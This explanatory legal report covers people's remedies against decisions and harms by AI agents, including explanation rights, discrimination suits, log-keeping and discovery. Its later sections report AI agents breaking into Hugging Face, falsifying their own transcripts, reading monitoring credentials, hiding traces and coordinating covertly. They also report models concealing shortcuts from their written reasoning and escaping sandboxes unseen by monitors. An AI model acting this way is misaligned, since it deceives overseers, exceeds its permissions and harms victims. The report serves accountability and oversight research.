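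In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

### What the company has to explain

The leading case on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated their finances too weak. The Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with a longer record at the same address. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

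The GDPR's right to an explanation comes from Article 15 and covers only automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act is wider in one respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a human made the final choice. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not those that private insurers use to handle claims.

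It is less clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 formally applied from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, does not postpone it. But the amendments do postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For hiring and credit systems, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, a date that Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives. Because the right depends on that classification, Nadia probably can't rely on Article 86 until then.

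Nadia may have to wait even longer. The amended Act covers systems that were on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent launched in 2026 and never significantly redesigned could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, unless a public authority uses it, in which case the deadline is August 2030. Most agents change often, but Nadia and the retailer could disagree about which changes are significant.

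### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim for both financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of the regulation. The Court of Justice has held that claimants must prove actual damage as well as a breach, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In a 2025 case about a job applicant whose details a bank had sent to the wrong person, the court accepted that feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage.

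Nadia would find it hard to prove a large loss. Even if the retailer broke Article 22, she would have to show that under a lawful procedure she would have got the job over 899 other applicants. A modest sum for distress is more realistic.

Article 82 may be more useful to Lena, the traveller whose hotel room an agent cancelled, because it does not exclude pure economic loss. That exclusion defeats her claim under the product liability directive and often in negligence. In Europe she could argue that the travel company's agent opened and changed her booking record, which is personal data, without a legal basis, and that this cost her €400. The company would reply that it never decided to open or change her data. Courts have not settled whether a company is responsible for data that its agent obtains by going beyond its task.

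Lena's claim against the hotel is safer. In a 2023 case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and that it does not escape liability merely because an outsider caused the damage. Lena would have to prove her loss and that the hotel's poor security caused it, but the hotel would have to prove that its booking system was appropriately secure.

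### Britain's looser rule

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement".

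Nadia could not successfully argue that the agent should never have decided her case, but her rights after the rejection would be much the same as in the EU. The reform therefore hurts people who want to avoid automated decisions more than people who want to challenge them.

### Suing over a biased hiring tool

In the United States, an employer generally does not have to tell applicants why it rejected them. Nadia would have to claim discrimination, under one of two main legal theories. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. The second theory suits cases involving software because Nadia would not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

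*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, which raised the question of whether a software supplier can be liable under laws written for employers.

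In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. She saw no good reason to treat software that rejects people differently from a human who does so. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, had supported the legal-agent theory, and the ruling aimed partly to avoid loopholes. The ruling also gives Nadia a single defendant that may have screened her for many employers.

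On 16 May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a collective action, which allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age discrimination claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that the alleged use of one recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" all the applicants was enough to treat them as being in a similar position. The judge could reconsider this after the parties had exchanged evidence.

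Workday then argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts covering other parts of the country had agreed, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also let the claims under California law proceed. Workday can raise its argument about age law again after a final judgment, so even a win for the applicants could be overturned.

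The second look has now begun. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse larger classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's side:

- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them.
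- The data that the parties exchanged contains no ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyse age. The expert also gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
- Each employer configures the tools and decides whom to reject, so Workday says a court could only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent.

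These are Workday's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get rejected or ignored anyway, and a tool could still change who is in the small group that succeeds. The first two arguments are more worrying for claimants. Nobody told them whether software had scored them, and a court may now hold their lack of knowledge against them. If the collective breaks up, each person would have to pay for their own case about a few rejected applications.

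An April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order does not stop private claims like Mobley's, but it means applicants can expect little federal help in bringing them.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Americans who are refused credit have had a right to know the reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender normally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The official comments on the regulation require these to be the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a lender's AI agent weighed thousands of details and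 the lender cannot tell which ones mattered, it cannot comply by guessing. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, who may learn only that the reason was "length of employment".

A credit applicant can sue a lender that breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for any loss, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an applicant who is refused credit also has the right to know which reporting agency supplied information used in the decision, to see the agency's file and to dispute errors in it.

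In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, under this second law, alleging that its scores of candidates are consumer reports. If the courts agree, people like Nadia would gain a right to see and correct what such a company holds about them without having to prove discrimination.

### California and Colorado from January 2027

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' new rules. California's rules cover only businesses above certain sizes, and only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, actually analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who clicks "approve" 900 times does not count as involved, so the rules would still cover the retailer.

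A covered business must let people opt out in advance or appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the decision. This requirement does not apply to tools used solely to assess whether someone can do a job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Nadia could therefore have no appeal, but she could still ask how the system processed her data, what it produced about her and how the retailer used the result.

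Colorado's law has a wider reach. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that Act ever took effect. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about a job, a home, a loan, insurance, education, health care or essential public services, even if a human makes the decision. Nadia would get the following:

1. A notice, which can be a public posting, that the retailer uses such a system.
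2. Within 30 days of a rejection, a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it, with a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of data it used.
3. A way to correct wrong facts about her, though not opinions, predictions or scores.
4. A human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Under the law's definition of human review, the reviewer must have training and authority, look at the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not simply default to it. But a retailer with 880 rejected applicants will say that reviewing every rejection this way is not commercially reasonable, and it may well be right.

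Nadia also can't enforce any of this herself. Only the state attorney general can, and until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general may sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law preserves existing discrimination claims and slightly strengthens them. A company cannot use the software as an excuse, and developers and deployers share liability according to fault and cannot contract out of responsibility for their own discrimination.

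The details were still changing in the autumn. Draft rules from August spelled out what human review requires (Byte Back, 2026), and the state issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year to comply. The attorney general's office had promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November, however, Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the start date.

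### Health insurers that deny care

Colorado's law covers decisions about insurance claims, but it treats insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms as already complying. It also exempts health plans covered by federal medical privacy law, except when they act as employers. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for care therefore needs another way to challenge the decision.

Several people have challenged such decisions in court. The family of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for his rehabilitation after 19 days, against his doctors' advice, and that they then paid about $150,000 for his care. They also allege that patients who appeal such denials win more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says that the program guides care planning and that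 its medical directors make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides state law in this area. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, because the policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. A company's written promise that a human will decide may be easier to enforce than any general right to a human decision.

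Cigna faces a similar suit in California over software that matched claims against lists of approved treatments. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed off on more than 300,000 denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account and says the software is not AI. California has since required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, but this would not have helped much if signing off on a denial in 1.2 seconds counts as making that decision.

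### Does human review change the outcome?

How a person can challenge an agent's decision depends a good deal on when a human gets involved. From 2014, Poland used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Staff at job centres could override it, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. They had little time, and some feared having to justify the change to a supervisor.

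Experiments also support this. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of job, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. They were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake, but a recruiter rushing through hundreds of applications may not be much better at resisting the bias.

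People sometimes catch software errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to override a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had information from the call, which someone shown only an AI agent's summary would not have.

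Review after a complaint looks far more effective. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that private Medicare insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded. Not all of the refusals involved software, and people presumably appeal when they have a good case, so the success rate for everyone else would be lower. Still, fewer than one refusal in ten was at least partly reversed, mainly because so few were appealed.

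### A rejection that nobody decided

All these rights depend on someone being able to point to a decision. An AI agent may instead make a long series of small choices. The retailer's agent might discard 60 applications as duplicates, shorten the others to five lines, rank the summaries and offer interview times until the slots run out. If it left Nadia's professional qualification out of her summary, she would have had no chance of an interview after that, even though none of these steps was a rejection.

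*SCHUFA* suits this problem fairly well because the court looked at which step actually determined the outcome. Colorado's law also covers ranking, but it excludes tools that only summarise information for a human without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result. If the agent had only written the summaries and a recruiter had done the ranking, the retailer could argue that Nadia has no rights under that law, even though she lost the interview because of the missing line.

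If the retailer asks the agent why Nadia came 214th, the model will write a new, plausible explanation that may not match what caused the ranking. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so passing on the agent's answer should not be enough.

A better method is to run the task again with one detail changed, repeating both versions many times because an agent's output varies from run to run. Suppose the agent invites Nadia in 9 of 100 runs with her real graduation year, and in 41 of 100 with a year two decades later. That is strong evidence that something closely tied to her age counted against her, even if the agent gives other reasons. But only the retailer or its supplier can run this test, and only if they still have the same version of the model, the same instructions and the other 899 applications.

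Even a successful challenge may come too late. The retailer has a month to reply under the GDPR, and 30 days just to send the explanation under Colorado's law. Neither law requires it to keep the job open in the meantime. A refused loan or a closed account can be corrected weeks later, but by the time a human reads Nadia's full application, someone else will probably have started the job.

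## What records prove what the agent did, and who can get them?

Nadia could test the retailer's agent only if the retailer had kept the old model, its instructions and the other applications. Most claims over AI agents also depend on records, and the defendant usually holds most of them.

Suppose a travel company's AI agent cancelled Lena's $400 hotel room to make space for another traveller. To win a negligence claim, she needs evidence showing that the company's agent sent the cancellation and who gave it the task. She also has to find out what the agent had permission to do, what information it received before it acted, and what people at the company knew.

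### A cancelled booking in eight records

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of an agent's instructions, permissions, actions and results. The invented trail below covers Lena's booking, number 5521, for a stay on 20 June.

| Time (UTC) | Record | What it helps prove | What Lena loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | A manager lets the agent cancel bookings without a human's approval | The company chose these permissions | The company can say the agent broke through its limits |
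| 9 June, 16:40 | The manager opens a warning from the developer that the agent sometimes cancels strangers' bookings | Someone knew of the risk | The company can call the harm unforeseeable |
| 12 June, 14:02:10 | The traveller asks for a room on 20 June | Who gave the task, and that the traveller did not ask for a cancellation | The company can blame the traveller |
| 12 June, 14:02:31 | The hotel's system reports that it is full and shows 5521 under another guest's name | What information the agent received | The company can say the agent mistook 5521 for the traveller's own booking |
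| 12 June, 14:03:05 | The agent sends a request to cancel 5521, signed with the company's key | This agent acted | Lena has to rely on the hotel's records |
| 12 June, 14:03:06 | The hotel's system confirms the cancellation | The request worked | The company can say something else cancelled the room |
| 12 June, 14:03:20 | The agent books the same room for the traveller | Why the cancellation happened | The cancellation looks like an unrelated glitch |
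| 12 June, 15:10 | A duty manager closes an automatic alert about the cancellation | Someone could have restored the room eight days before Lena arrived | The company can say it first heard of the problem from Lena |

The developer's warning would be in the manager's email, and the alert would be in whatever software staff use to handle problems, so a person who requests only "the agent's logs" might miss two of the best pieces of evidence of carelessness. The hotel should have its own copy of the cancellation request.

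Whether a missing record defeats Lena's case depends on the kind of claim she brings. If the travel company were strictly liable, the cancellation request, the hotel's confirmation and the new booking would prove most of her case. In a negligence claim, those records would show only that the agent caused her loss. She would also need a record of what people did, such as the change of permissions, the warning or the ignored alert.

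A full record can also help a defendant. If the traveller had told the agent to get a room by any means necessary, the record of that request would shift some of the blame to the traveller.

Getting such records admitted in an American court is fairly easy. The federal rules of evidence allow a qualified person to certify in writing that a system produces accurate records or that a copy matches the original, so Lena would not normally need an engineer to testify. The company could still argue that the records are wrong.

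### How to make a record hard to falsify

The order of events can decide a case, but computers' clocks may disagree. If the hotel's clock ran two minutes slow, its log would put the cancellation before the traveller's request. Companies can set their clocks from a common source and have an outside service add signed timestamps to important records. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The times it gives for the agents' messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) are reconstructed and may be slightly off.

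A hash chain makes later changes to a record visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and in a hash chain each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. Computers store text as numbers, so suppose the cancellation request is 412, the hotel's confirmation is 87 and the new booking is 650. A simplified way to calculate each fingerprint is to multiply the previous one by 7, add the new entry's number and keep the last three digits.

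| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone alters the request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation request | 412 | 413 |
| Hotel's confirmation | 7 × 412 + 87 = 2,971, so 971 | 7 × 413 + 87 = 2,978, so 978 |
| New booking | 7 × 971 + 650 = 7,447, so 447 | 7 × 978 + 650 = 7,496, so 496 |

Changing one digit of the booking number in the request changes every fingerprint after it. Real systems use rules such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are so long that nobody can in practice find a different text with the same fingerprint.

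The travel company could still alter the request and recalculate the whole chain, but it can't do that unnoticed if it has already sent the last fingerprint, 447, to someone outside the company. The outside copy would also reveal if the company deleted entries from the end of the log. But a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an event the software never recorded.

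AI agents sometimes create false entries in their records. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. A hash chain would have preserved those false entries, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded.

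The recording software has to run where the agent can't reach it, for example on a separate computer that all of the agent's requests pass through. The agent also must not be able to get that computer's passwords. OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about the agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

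The best check on a company's records is a matching record that someone else kept. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face's records also contained the network name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies had kept their records independently, so these matches were strong evidence that both were investigating the same attack.

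Outsiders can sometimes find such evidence too. The agents had stored pieces of their code in almost a million web addresses, which they created with a link-shortening website. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026) describes how a group of researchers followed these links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found. The links were still public more than two months after the attack, even though the agents had tried to delete some of their traces.

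Lena can't count on that kind of luck, but she can look for a simpler match. If the hotel's log shows a request at 14:03:05, signed by the travel company, to cancel 5521, the company will find it hard to deny that its agent sent it.

### Who has to keep logs, and for how long?

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Under Article 12, the developer must build the system to automatically record, throughout its lifetime, events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Logs from these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

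Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Older systems can remain exempt until their design changes significantly, as with Nadia's right to an explanation.

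A company may lawfully delete the log after six months, although a victim has three years to bring a claim under the EU's product liability directive. Regulators can demand the logs from a developer, but the Act gives harmed people no right to see them. The Act probably doesn't require any logs in Lena's case, because an agent that books hotels is unlikely to count as high-risk.

In the United States, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would require providers of consumer agents to keep auditable records in real time. This could also help a harmed person who doesn't use the agent, because a court can only order a company to hand over records that exist. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that violations could bring significant penalties, counted per user. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

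A company's report to a regulator may also provide evidence. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web points out that this duty starts when a model goes on the market, but the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face was an internal prototype. California, New York and Illinois also have reporting laws, but LawAI considers it far from clear that they covered the break-in.

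### Getting records without a lawsuit

In Europe, Lena can start with a subject access request, which asks an organisation for the personal data it holds about her. As with Nadia's request, it is free and the organisation normally has a month to answer. She should send one to the hotel and one to the travel company.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S was entitled to know when and why his account data had been looked up, but not normally the names of the employees who did it. By the same reasoning, the travel company should have to tell Lena when and why its agent opened her booking. The court withheld the names partly to protect the employees' rights, and an AI agent's identifier raises no such concern unless it also reveals the traveller.

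The request covers only data about Lena, so it won't get her the manager's permission settings, the developer's warning or most of what the traveller typed. Californians have a similar right against larger businesses, which normally have 45 days to answer.

Her next step is to send the company a preservation letter, which tells it to keep evidence. Fifteen state attorneys general sent one to OpenAI on 3 August 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in. The letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) lists eleven categories of material, including earlier break-ins, employees' complaints and the internal investigation. It also warns that a court could sanction OpenAI if it fails to preserve evidence.

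Lena's letter can be much shorter. It should give the booking number, date and time, and ask the travel company to switch off any automatic deletion. It should also name records a company might not think of as logs, such as the agent's permission settings, its standing instructions, the exact version of the model and staff emails about earlier cancellations.

An American company must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a letter like this makes it hard for the company to say it didn't expect one. If it carelessly loses electronic records that can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to Lena's case. The judge can tell the jury to assume the lost records were bad for the company only if the company meant to deprive her of them. A company that nobody plans to sue generally has no duty to keep records until it receives a subpoena,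 so a letter to the model developer may achieve little.

### Discovery and the usual objections

After filing a lawsuit in the United States, Lena can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence to the other. She can demand documents, question employees under oath and subpoena companies that are not part of the case. Courts limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case. A judge won't make the travel company spend $50,000 searching its files over a $400 room, but could well order it to produce everything about booking 5521, the agent's permissions and any similar complaints.

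Small claims courts are cheaper, but often have little or no discovery. California's small claims courts allow no discovery before the hearing, though a claimant can subpoena someone to bring documents to the hearing. In England, a claimant can ask a court to order a likely defendant to disclose documents before the case begins. The EU's product liability directive also provides for disclosure, but not for a purely financial loss like Lena's.

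A well-drafted demand also asks about records that no longer exist. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which followed the letter to OpenAI, told the company to explain who had destroyed any missing document, when, how and why. Alabama could demand this without suing. Lena's lawyer could copy the wording, but would need a lawsuit to enforce the demand.

The travel company may object that the records contain trade secrets. American courts rarely let a company withhold everything for that reason. They usually require disclosure under a protective order, which may allow only Lena's lawyers and independent experts to see the material. This protects the company but makes the case more expensive for Lena, who has to pay the experts.

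Companies also object that logs contain other people's private information. OpenAI resisted handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations on this ground in its copyright litigation with the New York Times. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered it to produce them with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Lena needs only one conversation, and the company could remove the traveller's name from it.

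A company may have a better argument for withholding its internal investigation, because American law protects confidential legal advice and material prepared for a lawsuit. OpenAI's technical report mentions that outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted the company's lawyers. That arrangement doesn't always keep a report confidential. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia made the bank Capital One hand over a report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned it even without the prospect of litigation. Even when an investigator's report stays secret, the original logs don't become privileged just because a lawyer has read them.

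### What OpenAI released about its agents

In late July 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI to publish all the agents' traces so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had agreed to neither request, and no regulator had ordered it to disclose anything.

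Delangue later told CBS that by "traces" he meant what the engineers had asked the agents to do and the steps the agents then took. In the same interview, he argued that the law should require companies to disclose such attacks (The Next Web, *Hugging Face's CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*).

A victim with excellent records of its own can still lack records of what happened on the other party's side. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts OpenAI's thin first answer, seven new bullet points on its blog, with a 23-page report by Hugging Face, which had counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. But the public learned from OpenAI, not from Hugging Face's report, which program the agents had used to reach the internet.

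OpenAI disclosed more on 26 August in a 37-page report. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the report still left out code, the instructions that staff had given the agents, and the messages that agents had left for one another. OpenAI's staff had already shown some of those messages in a conference talk.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate report that day. Their three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from that reasoning. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models,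 and it admitted it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

This was unusually open for a company that had just caused such damage, and researchers learned a great deal from it. It would help a claimant less, because OpenAI chose the investigators and the period they examined, and the claimant could not check the transcripts. In November OpenAI began letting METR and three other organisations work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*), but harmed people still have no access of their own.

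Companies also don't always disclose incidents voluntarily. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two researchers searching the open web found 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI knew about the May incident but did not disclose it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions another attack from May, on the software service RubyGems, that independent researchers also uncovered.

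### Why an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Lena would like to find a line in which the agent wrote that 5521 belonged to another guest but that cancelling it would free a room. METR used this kind of reasoning to work out why agents had joined the attack, and the most common reason was to learn how the test they were taking scored their answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs of planned misbehaviour, but warns that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

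The main problem is that an agent's written reasoning can leave out what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that during one training run, the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google found that the model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better. So the travel company proves very little by pointing out that its agent's reasoning never mentions cancelling a stranger's booking.

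Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Deciding to cancel a booking takes far less thought, so an agent could do it without leaving any written reasoning for Lena to find.

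Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the report, that some properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening faster than they had expected.

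Even when the reasoning exists, the deployer may not have it, because developers hide the raw text from customers, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need this text to see when an agent is going wrong. Because developers withhold it, Lena may also have to subpoena the developer for reasoning that the travel company never received.

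Records of actions are better evidence, but someone has to look at them in time. AISI told models to break out of simulated test environments while an automated monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs. If monitors miss such actions, a company may find out only when a victim complains, and by then it may have deleted the log.

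*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts let an agent's pursuit of a goal stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care its makers took. The court would then trace these back to the people who built, deployed and used the agent. The part about safety features would help Lena most, because it leads directly to the manager who switched off human approval. The stand-in for intent is weaker, because even if all the agent's steps served the goal of getting a room, that would not show that anyone at the travel company wanted Lena to lose hers.

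## What can public authorities and group lawsuits achieve?

Even with perfect records, Lena would probably spend more on a lawsuit than the $400 she lost. If the travel company's agent cancelled 5,000 strangers' hotel rooms and each person lost $400, the losses would total $2 million, but no single victim would have a good reason to hire a lawyer. Many of them would blame the hotel and never learn about the agent.

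Sometimes a government authority, a nonprofit or a lawyer representing all the victims can bring the case instead. The remedy then determines what Lena gets. Restitution makes a company give back money it wrongly obtained, while civil penalties go to the state. An injunction protects future guests but doesn't reimburse Lena for her room.

| Who acts | What they can obtain | What could reach Lena |
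|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | An order to stop, and refunds in some cases | A refund, if a specific rule or statute allows it |
| California's attorney general | An order to stop, penalties and restitution | Restitution, if the company obtained her money |
| A nonprofit using California's Unfair Competition Law | Mainly an order to stop | Usually no money |
| Lawyers for a class of victims | Damages | A share, after the lawyers' fees |
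| An authority enforcing the EU's AI Act | Corrections and fines | No money |
| An EU consumer organisation | An order to stop and compensation | Compensation, if the law already entitles her to it |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to the complaint described in Constantin's *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models or software, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*.

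Hugging Face has the most obvious claim but has not sued. Few ordinary people could show a loss, though the owners of the five datasets might. The two main lawsuits over the attack therefore come from a nonprofit and a state, neither of which was the target.

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face was not taking action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

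LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing such access. It also lets the owner of a hacked computer, or of the data on it, sue for compensation. LASST owned neither, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge business practices that break other laws.

To use that law, LASST must itself have lost money or property. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack instead of doing other work. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that diverting staff to respond to an insurer's policy could be enough, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST therefore has a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement.

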